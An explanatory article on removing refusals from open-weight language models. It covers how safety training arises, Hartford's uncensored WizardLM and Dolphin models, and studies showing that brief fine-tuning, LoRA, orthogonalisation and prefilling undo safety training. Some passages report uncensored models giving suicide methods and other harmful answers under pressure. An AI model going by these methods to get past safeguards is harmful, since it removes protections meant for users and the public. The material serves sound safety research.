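# Uncensored fine-tunes and abliteration: removing refusals from open-weight models instead of prompting around them

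## Refusals, open weights and the two ways around them

Uncensored fine-tunes and abliterated models are altered copies of published language models that answer requests the originals decline. Companies usually train their chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and this response is called a refusal. A user can try to get around a refusal by rewording the request until the model complies, and a wording that works is called a prompt jailbreak. If the developer has put the model's weights (its parameters) online for anyone to download, the user can also change the model instead of the request. Hobbyists began doing this in 2023 by training models on data with the refusals removed, which produces an uncensored fine-tune. Later they began editing the weights directly, which they call abliteration.

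### How a model comes to refuse

Every chat model begins as a base model. At this stage, its developer trains it on an enormous body of text only to predict the next token (a word or part of one). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes such a model as treating an instruction as text to complete, not as a command. Given a question about tax law, the model may produce an answer or four more questions about tax law, since the training text also contains lists of questions.

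Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI described an early and influential recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The labellers then ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers used the rankings for reinforcement learning, which makes the preferred kinds of output more likely. People preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training had changed how the model handled requests, and it is hard to attribute the preference to a gain in knowledge.

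Refusals enter the training data in this phase as one kind of sample answer among many, and they can be a small part of it. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the training stages of an unusually open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The assistant version went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million examples, then preference tuning on about 150,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, then reinforcement learning. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), one safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the 2.1 million examples, about 0.5%.

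Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each released stage of training. They gave it the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had a second model label each final answer safe or unsafe. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and was 3.9% after the remaining stages, so nearly all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8%, then rose to 9.8%. These rates measure unsafe answers, not compliance. The difference matters most for the base model, whose rambling answers can be labelled safe even when it hasn't refused.

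Refusing a request is also different from lacking the knowledge to answer it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the text used to train the base model for these open-weight releases, and in post-training it taught the models to refuse a wide range of requests. Removing the refusals produces a model that complies, but it can still draw only on what it learned and what the user supplies.

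### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

The weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay put; gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion of them. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from its weights and a particular input, afresh for each token. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current chat models, the activations for each token collect in a running vector, the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

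$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The attention block (Attn) reads the vectors of all tokens up to and including $i$ and adds its result to the vector for token $i$. The MLP, a small network that handles each token separately, then adds its own result. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. In gpt-oss-120b, the vector has 2,880 entries and passes through 36 layers. Because every layer contributes by addition, researchers can look for a direction in the vector space that tracks refusal. Arditi and colleagues found one in each of the 13 chat models they examined.

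Fine-tuning means further training from the existing weights, usually on a much smaller dataset. The training program compares the model's output with the wanted output, calculates which small change to each weight would narrow the gap, makes those changes and repeats. Doing this for every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) avoids most of that memory use. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model runs on $W + BA$. A square matrix with 2,880 rows has about 8.3 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 92,160, or 1.1% as many. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a test suite for attacks that alter a model's weights or activations, count adapters and abliteration among the cheap methods that let more people carry out such attacks.

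Running the result also takes hardware, and compression reduces how much is needed. A quantised copy stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of precision. OpenAI released gpt-oss already quantised, with most weights at 4.25 bits, so that the smaller model, with 20.9 billion parameters, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. Volunteers often compress other models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, describes a tier of people who repackage uncensored models for consumer machines.

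### Hosted and downloaded models

The user of a hosted model sends text to a provider's computers and gets text back, and the provider controls everything in between. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the provider can therefore do: monitor usage, limit its rate, cut off an account, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things to that copy. Many legitimate users want this freedom from the developer's control because it lets them work in private and adapt a model to a language or specialism that its developer neglected.

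Many providers run separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, so a jailbreak against a hosted model may have to get past these filters as well as the model's own refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship such filters with an open-weight model, but the person running it can trivially switch them off. The model's own refusals are then the only obstacle left on a private machine, which is why the uncensoring methods that 10a Labs catalogue all target refusals in the weights.

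Casper and colleagues also compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues were writing. OpenAI had acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to get around refusals, and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

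Some cases fall between the two. A provider may let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API, where the customer supplies the examples and the provider runs the training and can screen the data. A closed model's weights can also leak. But an ordinary user of a closed model controls little beyond the prompt.

### Two search problems

Both routes are searches, and writing them in one notation makes the difference exact. Let $M_{\theta_0}$ be the released model with its weights $\theta_0$, let $G$ be a request that it would refuse, and let Judge be a test, usually another model, that returns True when a response $R$ fulfils $G$. The definition in *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for prompt attacks, asks for a prompt $P$ that makes the judge return True. Since models answer with some randomness, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has the same problem in terms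 of probability:

$$\max_{P}\ \Pr_{R \sim M_{\theta_0}(P)}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(R, G) = \text{True}\big]$$

The weights $\theta_0$ do not change. The judge compares the response with the original request $G$, not the reworded prompt $P$, because the rewording may have changed the request so much that its aim is no longer clear (*SoK*, 2026).

The weight search leaves the request alone and varies the model:

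$$\max_{\theta}\ \Pr_{G \sim D,\ R \sim M_{\theta}(G)}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(R, G) = \text{True}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,U(\theta_0)$$

$D$ is a collection of harmful requests, because the searcher wants a model that complies generally. $U$ measures how useful the model is, and $\epsilon$ is the loss of usefulness the searcher will accept. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper on a defence against abliteration, calls this aim "capability-preserving refusal removal".

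Hossain and colleagues quantified the condition. For each pair of a model and an attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers while lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some altered models scored as highly harmful even though the alteration had damaged them too badly to be of much practical help. A stricter condition limits how far the old and new models differ in the probabilities they assign to the next token on harmless prompts, usually measured by KL divergence. Both conditions define "close to the original" by what the model does, so the weights may change a little or a lot.

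The prompt search has no such condition because it leaves the model unchanged. Arditi and colleagues cite evidence that a jailbreak prompt can itself make the answer worse. That damage is limited to the conversation in which the user sends the prompt, whereas an edit to the weights affects every answer the model gives afterwards.

Prompts and weights are also very different to search. Prompts are discrete, and the vocabulary of gpt-oss, 201,088 tokens, allows about $10^{106}$ strings of only 20 tokens, with no smooth path from one to the next. Weights are continuous, so an attacker with enough memory can compute which way to nudge each one, as ordinary training does. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared five prompt attacks with six attacks on weights or activations and found that, as they had implemented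 them, the attacks on weights or activations needed less computation. Training updates are a natural unit for the effort of attacking weights. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, count how many an attacker needs before the model's error on a set of target answers drops below a chosen level.

The two routes are less separate than the formulas suggest. Some of the strongest prompt attacks use the model's gradients to choose tokens, which requires access to the weights. Open weights therefore also help attackers who search for prompts, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. How well such prompts transfer between models is unsettled; Arditi and colleagues called it unclear in 2024.

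### What each search should cost, and who can reverse it

Several expectations follow from this set-up, and the cases in the later sections can bear them out or count against them.

Almost anyone should be able to search for prompts that get around refusals, because it takes only a text box. Searching for changes to the weights that remove refusals requires access to the weights, some skill and hardware that can hold the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive. But once one person has altered a model and shared it, everybody else can download it, so the number of people who search for weight changes may be a poor guide to the number who use the altered models.

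Someone who removes refusals by editing weights works once per model, though an edit made for one model does not automatically fit its successor. Someone searching for prompts usually has to start again with each request. Prompts that work across many requests reduce this repetition, but they tend to be weaker, though not always by much. In the comparison by Arditi and colleagues, an attack that optimised a separate string for each request succeeded on 34.5% of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B, against 20.0% for a version that used the same string for all requests. For Alibaba's Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.5% and 73.3%.

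Releasing a model's weights openly is what makes a way around its refusals permanent, whether users prompt the model or edit it. A provider can patch a hosted model against a known prompt, but a prompt that works on a downloaded model will keep working on that copy for as long as someone keeps it. Nobody can recall an edited file either. Editing also saves the compliance in the file, so the next person to run it doesn't need to know any trick, or even that the original refused.

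Prompt jailbreaks remain the usual way around refusals in closed models, because most users can change only the prompt. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, is based on the observation that plain-language attacks still apply to a broad range of deployed systems. Closed models are also usually more capable. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models lag by 6 to 12 months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at several months. Someone who wants the most capable model available to answer a request it refuses will therefore usually have to find a prompt that works.

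## WizardLM-Uncensored: training on data with the refusals taken out

Filters had annoyed users of hosted AI services for two years before good chat models could run on home computers. In April 2021 Latitude, which made the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, added a filter to stop players from using OpenAI's GPT-3 to write sexual scenes involving children. The filter also caught harmless stories, and players objected that staff could read the private stories it flagged. Some left for NovelAI, a paid service that opened that summer, or KoboldAI, free software for running story-writing models on their own computers. Users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters that opened in 2022, similarly objected to its block on sexual content. Some of them later helped build Pygmalion, an open-weight model for role-play.

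General-purpose chat models followed in 2023, and Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, made some of the best-known uncensored ones. His *Uncensored Models*, published on 15 May, explained how he had made them and summed up his reasons as "science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz". A commenter told him that he really just wanted erotic role-play. On 8 May, a user had thanked him on the page of his smallest model in a post titled *You're doing gods work son* (Delcos, 2023). In July, the New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023) described a wave of new chatbots that lacked many of the big companies' guardrails.

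It is harder to say whether the same people had been writing jailbreak prompts. Hartford's essay doesn't mention them, and the best evidence concerns criminals. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 malicious services and projects built on language models, collected between February and September 2023. It found 182 jailbreak prompts aimed at hosted models, as well as sellers using uncensored models. Its table of 14 commercial services attributes three to jailbreak prompts and five to uncensored models, but the two groups are not clearly distinct. Two of the five, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, called older OpenAI models over the internet. The web traffic of a third, EscapeGPT, named OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and contained a setting labelled "jailbreak". The evidence for a downloadable model was clearest for FreedomGPT, which appeared to use a fine-tune called Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored.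 Lin and colleagues found that most of the services prompted an existing model and did no fine-tuning of their own.

Nobody seems to have counted hobbyists in a similar way, but a more recent exchange shows how easily a person can move from one method to the other. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that a user of a cybercrime forum asked for ways around a model's guardrails so that he could use it for scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic, a tool that edits a model's weights.

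### Refusals inherited from ChatGPT

The open chat models of early 2023 refused requests largely because ChatGPT did. Their makers started from a base model, often Meta's LLaMA, and needed many thousands of instructions with good answers to train it on. The cheap way to get the answers was to ask ChatGPT. Some of what came back was refusals, and a model that trained on them learned when to refuse and how to word it. Alignment, as Hartford put it, passed down "like a big brother teaching little brother". (By alignment he meant the refusals and values that a company trains into its model.)

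He gave an example from the data behind WizardLM, one of these models. The instruction is a request, framed as a spy story, for a short message hidden in the last letters of some quotations about success. In the recorded answer, the assistant declines, saying it cannot help with illegal activities "including espionage", so a model trained on this pair learns to refuse a word puzzle.

Hartford ran a script over the WizardLM dataset, which had about 70,000 pairs of instructions and answers, to delete as many pairs with refusals or "biased" answers as he could. He had adapted the script from an anonymous account's earlier work on the data for Vicuna, another open chat model, and credited that work with a link. He then trained LLaMA on the remaining pairs, following the original WizardLM procedure as closely as he could. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took "maybe 26 hours" on four rented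 A100 graphics processors. He also released versions with 13 and 30 billion parameters.

That price leaves out the most expensive part, generating the dataset, which other people had already paid for before Hartford filtered it. Later in May, Hartford built a companion chatbot called Samantha from his own data. By his account, collecting about 6,000 conversations from GPT-4 took six days and $1,000, whereas training a 7-billion-parameter model on them took one hour on four A100s.

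How well the method worked is less clear, because Hartford reported no refusal rates or capability scores in the essay. He offered one test, a request for obscene insults, which ChatGPT declined. He promised that his own model would be "much more compliant", but he didn't print its response.

*Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, a 404 Media article published later in 2023, describes a reporter's informal test of ChatGPT, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored and a small version of Dolphin, Hartford's next project. ChatGPT declined to describe methods of suicide. Dolphin first gave a warning and a hotline number, and listed methods only when the reporter insisted. When the reporter asked for a plan to round up the Jews in the United States, Dolphin explained what was wrong with the question, then under pressure offered some ideas about which agencies would have to cooperate. Dolphin described claims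 linking race and intelligence as myths, while WizardLM-7B-Uncensored answered that there was "some evidence" for them.

These were single conversations, so they can't establish a refusal rate, but they suggest that filtering weakens a model's tendency to refuse without removing it entirely. The reporter still had to push the model, which is a mild form of prompting around a refusal.

### Leaving refusals out of a model, and removing them from one

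Hartford's method never touches a model that refuses. Write $T(\theta; S)$ for the weights that result from training a model with weights $\theta$ on a set $S$ of instructions and answers. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights of the base model and $F$ the part of $S$ that the filter deletes. Then the original WizardLM and the uncensored one are

$$\theta_{\text{original}} = T(\theta_b;\, S), \qquad \theta_{\text{uncensored}} = T(\theta_b;\, S \setminus F)$$

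Both start from $\theta_b$. The uncensored model was never trained on refusals, apart from any that the filter missed, so it did not have to unlearn them. Removing refusals from a finished chat model with weights $\theta_0$ means undoing the effect of earlier training, either by training further from those weights, which gives $T(\theta_0; S')$ for some new data $S'$, or by editing $\theta_0$ directly.

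Hartford's approach fits the Olmo 3 measurements described earlier, in which supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the fall in unsafe answers. A model fine-tuned without the refusals would miss most of what teaches it to refuse. Removing them would probably do little damage to the model's usefulness, since the rest of the instruction data and the training procedure stay the same, but Hartford did not test this.

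The approach requires both the base model's weights and the instruction data. The makers of WizardLM had put their instruction data online. If a company withholds either the weights or the data, outsiders cannot repeat its training with the refusals left out. They can instead assemble their own dataset, as Hartford did for Dolphin, or modify the finished chat model.

It also makes WizardLM-Uncensored an unusual example of a weight search. Hartford filtered the refusals out of the data and then trained the model as usual, rather than looking for a change to the weights that would stop a model refusing. His result therefore doesn't show how hard refusals are to remove from a model that has already learned them, which researchers began to measure later in 2023.

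### Hartford's four arguments

Hartford began by conceding that OpenAI's alignment was "pretty good" for general purposes and that public chatbots were right to resist dangerous questions, but he argued that other models should exist alongside them. Two days after the essay, he published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He had asked GPT-4 to write objections to his essay and then a defence of it. He found some validity on both sides but said his own argument was stronger.

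He first argued that people with different values should have different models. He wrote that ChatGPT reflects American popular culture and has a liberal and progressive bias, linking to the Brookings Institution, Fox News, the New York Post and The Decoder in support. Open models trained on its answers take on the same outlook, he argued, but Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model of their own. There was some commercial demand for this kind of variety. In an article that Low (2024) reposted, Jerry Meng, who founded the companion app Kindroid in May 2023, said he wanted an AI to suit both a "New York artist" and someone from the Deep South. He explained that starting without the usual guardrails gave users the most freedom to define a companion's personality.

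One commenter on the essay granted that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how Hartford would recognise a biased answer when filtering the data, and whether he wouldn't just be adding his own bias in another direction. The essay contains no definition of bias that would answer this. Refusals tend to follow a formula, but calling an answer biased takes a political judgement, and whoever writes the filter makes that judgement for every later user. Deleting answers also produces only a single model, still trained mostly on ChatGPT's answers. To get a Muslim or Republican model, each group would have to add its own views.

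Others worried about the groups that would do so. GPT-4's rebuttal gave the example of extremists who want a model to spread their ideology, and its defence treated this as a matter for the police. According to the First Amendment Coalition's summary of the New York Times article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that it is easy to retrain an uncensored chatbot to push a particular story, and that it could then produce endless variations that sound like real people.

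Hartford's second argument, that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, is easier to accept. Novelists write about murderers and torturers, erotic role-play is legal, and in the spy puzzle a model had learned to refuse something harmless. He also defended curiosity about how to build a bomb, because knowing how is completely different from building one. That is true, but a model has no reliable way to tell who is merely curious. WYSU reported a claim, passed on by the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, that somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for destroying a building. This is one person's boast and weak evidence of what the AI could do. Still, it points to a gap in Hartford's argument, because a filter that deleted the refusals about fiction and kept the ones about explosives would have served novelists just as well. Hartford set out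 to delete as many of both as he could.

Hartford also appealed to ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He wrote that his toaster, car, lighter and knife don't argue with him, and asked why his AI should. In the model card for the 13-billion-parameter version, QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* (QuixiAI is a later name for his account), he added a gun to the list and told users that they alone were responsible for what they did with the model or published from it. A rebuttal written by GPT-4 included the objection that an AI can affect society in ways that a toaster cannot. Hartford's car and gun examples support that objection better, because many governments license drivers and restrict who may buy a gun, as well as holding the users responsible.

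Owning the computer also didn't make the weights on it Hartford's outright, since, as he had noted in March 2023, Meta licensed LLaMA for personal or academic purposes only. And a right to alter one's own copy of a model doesn't obviously extend to publishing the altered copy for strangers. GPT-4's answer, in the defence it wrote for him, was to punish misuse and leave the tool alone. How well that works depends on whether anyone can trace the misuse, and the developer has no record of how a model is used on a private machine.

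His last argument was for what he called composable alignment. He reasoned that people who want to choose a model's values must start from an instruction-following model with none built in, then add their own. The model card suggests adding them with a separate adapter. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media. He wanted service providers to control it, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each have an AI that suited them. With a shared starting model, such organisations would not each have to repeat the instruction training.

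It is doubtful that they *must* start there. The training script Hartford published for Samantha shows that he trained it directly on LLaMA, with its character written into the conversations and no uncensored model in between. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about ownership. A service provider can add a layer of alignment and keep it there for its customers, but someone who runs a model at home and wants an AI that never argues has no reason to install one. Hartford released his uncensored WizardLM models without such a layer.

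### Dolphin and the Venice commission

Dolphin began in 2023 as an open imitation of Orca, a Microsoft model trained on GPT-4's worked explanations. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing through a grant. Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the project and could only decide whether he should thank it on release. He again said that the information was already in the base model and that his aim was to separate the alignment from the instruction training.

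For some time, the Dolphin models were trained the same way. For example, Hartford and his group trained Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 2.9.3 Mistral Nemo 12b* from a base model by the French company Mistral AI, on a dataset they had filtered to remove alignment. The Dolphin family became popular with developers, and 10a Labs found that 30% of the applications that use uncensored models use a Dolphin model.

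The commission from Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models and advertises its privacy, changed the method. 10a Labs report that Venice commissioned Dolphin's creator to produce an uncensored version of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model. The hosting company FriendliAI reproduces the developers' own description in *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* The developers instead call the work a "collaborative project" to make the most uncensored version of that model, and say it became the default for all Venice users.

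This time the developers started from a finished chat model, with whatever refusals Mistral had trained into it. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for AI models, identifies it as Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501. According to 10a Labs, the developers used both fine-tuning and orthogonalisation, the kind of weight edit behind abliteration. Dolphin's makers, who had earlier left refusals out of the training data, were now removing them from a trained model. A later release, *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, does the same to a model by the American company Arcee AI. Its developers say that it "directly decensors" the model through reinforcement learning in environments they built to "de-align" models.

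OpenRouter's *New privacy focused provider drop Venice* (2025), a July announcement, reports that Venice's edition refused 2.2% of requests, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures come from a seller. Refusal rates depend heavily on which questions are asked and on who or what judges the answers, so the gap between the models is more believable than the 2.2%.

The reasons for building the model had changed less than the method. In text reproduced by FriendliAI, the developers complain that companies such as OpenAI control the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and alter or withdraw models as they wish, which breaks their customers' software. This is Hartford's argument about ownership, now addressed to businesses. But Venice's customers use a hosted service, so they don't own the model they use any more than ChatGPT's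 customers do. They need neither a graphics card nor a jailbreak prompt, and 10a Labs gives the price of a later version as $0.20 per million input tokens. Anyone who wants to run the model at home can download it, and 10a Labs counted 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face.

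## The fine-tuning experiments that undid safety training

In the summer of 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with extensive safety training, and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on its servers. Researchers could then measure how easily further training removes a chat model's refusals. By November, four groups had reported that a little of it removed most of them.

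In four studies from 2023, researchers fine-tuned finished chat models on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues) attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) covered eight open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters from five organisations. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish) attacked the largest Llama 2-Chat. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) used a GPT-4 fine-tuning interface that OpenAI did not yet offer generally. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training based on people's rankings of a model's answers.)

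| Study | Model | Examples | Cost | Harmful requests, before and after | General benchmarks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | under $0.20 | harmful answers: 1.8%, 88.8% | MT-Bench: 8.00, 7.46 (after 100 examples) |
| Yang and colleagues | eight models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 | one GPU-hour | violations: 0–25.5%, 98–99.5% | average of six tests: changes between −1.0 and +2.6 points |
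| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | dataset withheld | under $200 | refusals: 95%, 0.6% | MMLU: 62%, 63% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | under $245 | harmful answers: 6.8%, 94.9% | MMLU: 82.0%, 81.3% |

The change is large in every study, but the groups measured success differently, so the small differences between their final figures mean little. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as successes. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, so a useless answer that didn't refuse would have counted as a success. Zhan and colleagues had a person judge the answers to only 59 requests, and their successes included answers that complied while trying to talk the user out of going ahead.

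Llama 2-Chat 7B was slightly more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3%. The ten-example run updated the weights only five times. Yang and colleagues estimated that the 13-billion-parameter version's safety training used about 100,000 examples, but fine-tuning on 50 of their own raised its violation rate from zero to 93%.

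The effect also spread beyond the training examples. Yang and colleagues tested their models on 200 questions from three categories of harm left out of the training data. They had trained only in English, but the altered 13-billion-parameter Llama also gave unsafe answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, up from about 19% in each language before the fine-tuning. Memorising a hundred answers could not have produced this result, so the training must have weakened a general tendency to refuse.

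Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on example answers from a weaker model, an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 picked up the weaker model's compliance without dropping to its level of ability, and still scored far above GPT-3.5 Turbo on most of the general benchmarks.

Lermen and colleagues compared their method with a simple prompt jailbreak. With the prompt, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35% to 55% of requests on one test, while the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model refused about 1% without a jailbreak. A stronger prompt attack would have narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning and prompting also work in combination. The fine-tuned GPT-4 refused 6 of 16 harder requests that Zhan and colleagues had written, then answered all six after a conversation that pushed it to agree, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing.

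The average benchmark scores look reassuring for anyone who wants a useful uncensored model, but they can hide changes on individual tests. Baichuan 2 7B, one of Yang's models, lost 6.3 points on a test of physical common sense and gained 7.9 on a reasoning test. MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10, showed more damage than the multiple-choice tests did. The harmful content was not the main cause, since one pass over a popular collection of harmless instructions lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 8.00 to 6.68, more than the 100 harmful examples did. Qi and colleagues thought this unsurprising because OpenAI had already trained the model on high-quality data, and more instruction training could easily make it worse.

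### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the models' refusals. Qi and colleagues found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on one harmless dataset raised the share of test requests it answered harmfully from 5.5% to 31.8%, and a second dataset raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on three harmless datasets, each of which raised the rate from below 1% to between 12.1% and 18.8%.

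Researchers offered two possible reasons why fine-tuning weakened refusals. New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Training only for helpfulness may also work against earlier training to refuse harmful requests. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most consistently.

Some apparently harmless data contains harmful material that nobody has noticed. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) describes such a case in models that handle images as well as text. Retraining them without the harmful samples restored only part of their safety, so those samples don't seem to account for the whole loss.

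How much of its safety training a model loses varies widely with the model and the fine-tuning task. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-Chat 7B to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it on school mathematics raised the rate to only 3.3%. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B started at 1.8% and did not exceed 2.9% after training on any of the three harmless tasks they tried.

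A company that adapts a chat model can therefore weaken its refusals without noticing. The 2023 paper gives the example of a school tutoring app. The model may teach well, and its makers may trust the original developer's safety training. The result is far from an uncensored fine-tune, since even the worst of these models gave harmful answers to less than a third of the requests. But models with weakened refusals probably outnumber those labelled uncensored. Adding 500 examples of refusals to the harmless data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers from 31.8% of requests to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

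### A few tokens deep

In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues proposed an explanation for why so little training is enough. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Since a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a harmful answer with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to a request $G$ is a product:

$$\Pr(r_{1:n} \mid G) = \Pr(r_1 \mid G)\;\Pr(r_{2:n} \mid G, r_1)$$

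Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. The model then almost never begins a harmful answer, but if something gets it past the opening, it may continue much as the base model would. Ordinary safety training does little to change how it continues. The sample refusals people write refuse from the start, so they don't show the model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it also produces few harmful answers for reinforcement learning to penalise.

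Llama 2-Chat 7B opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests. Qi and colleagues then forced its base model to start its answers with the beginning of a refusal. The most effective wording reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that text that starts by refusing usually goes on refusing.

They also did the reverse, starting the chat model's reply with the opening of a harmful answer, which is called prefilling. With five tokens prefilled, Llama 2-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens, in 57.0%. On such answers, the chat model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's much more at the first few tokens than later, as measured by KL divergence.

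Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the model's predictions most at the same early tokens. Those predictions were furthest from the wanted answer, so they produced the largest adjustments. Six weight updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

An experiment with a modified training objective is better evidence that the early tokens matter than these measurements, which only show where the changes occur. The modified objective strongly discouraged changes to the model's probabilities for the first five tokens and allowed much more change later. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then left Llama 2-Chat with a rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the usual objective. The model still learned two of three harmless tasks almost as well as with the usual objective, and scored about four points lower on the third, mathematics. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers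 could impose this objective, but someone with the weights would use the usual one.

As the 2024 paper acknowledges, other researchers have found similar differences between base and chat models outside safety, so the concentration at the start of answers may partly reflect chat training in general. Qi and colleagues also trained Llama 2-Chat to break off a harmful answer and refuse, which reduced the success rate of prefilling five tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the refusals, although in several cases it was less successful than before.

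More recent work supports the claim that standard training is shallow, but suggests it doesn't have to be. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard form of preference tuning with a staged one across three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, and resisted prefilling better.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's activations there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. Activations at the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. So a model can keep writing a harmful answer even though its activations contain the information needed to recognise it as harmful. The "few tokens" account describes the model's output and leaves open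 how the network represents refusal internally.

### What fine-tuning needs that a prompt does not

Fine-tuning needs example answers, which a prompt jailbreak does not, as well as computing power and access to the weights or a fine-tuning interface. Zhan and colleagues estimated that writing the requests, generating the answers and filtering them cost about $180, compared with about $63 for the training.

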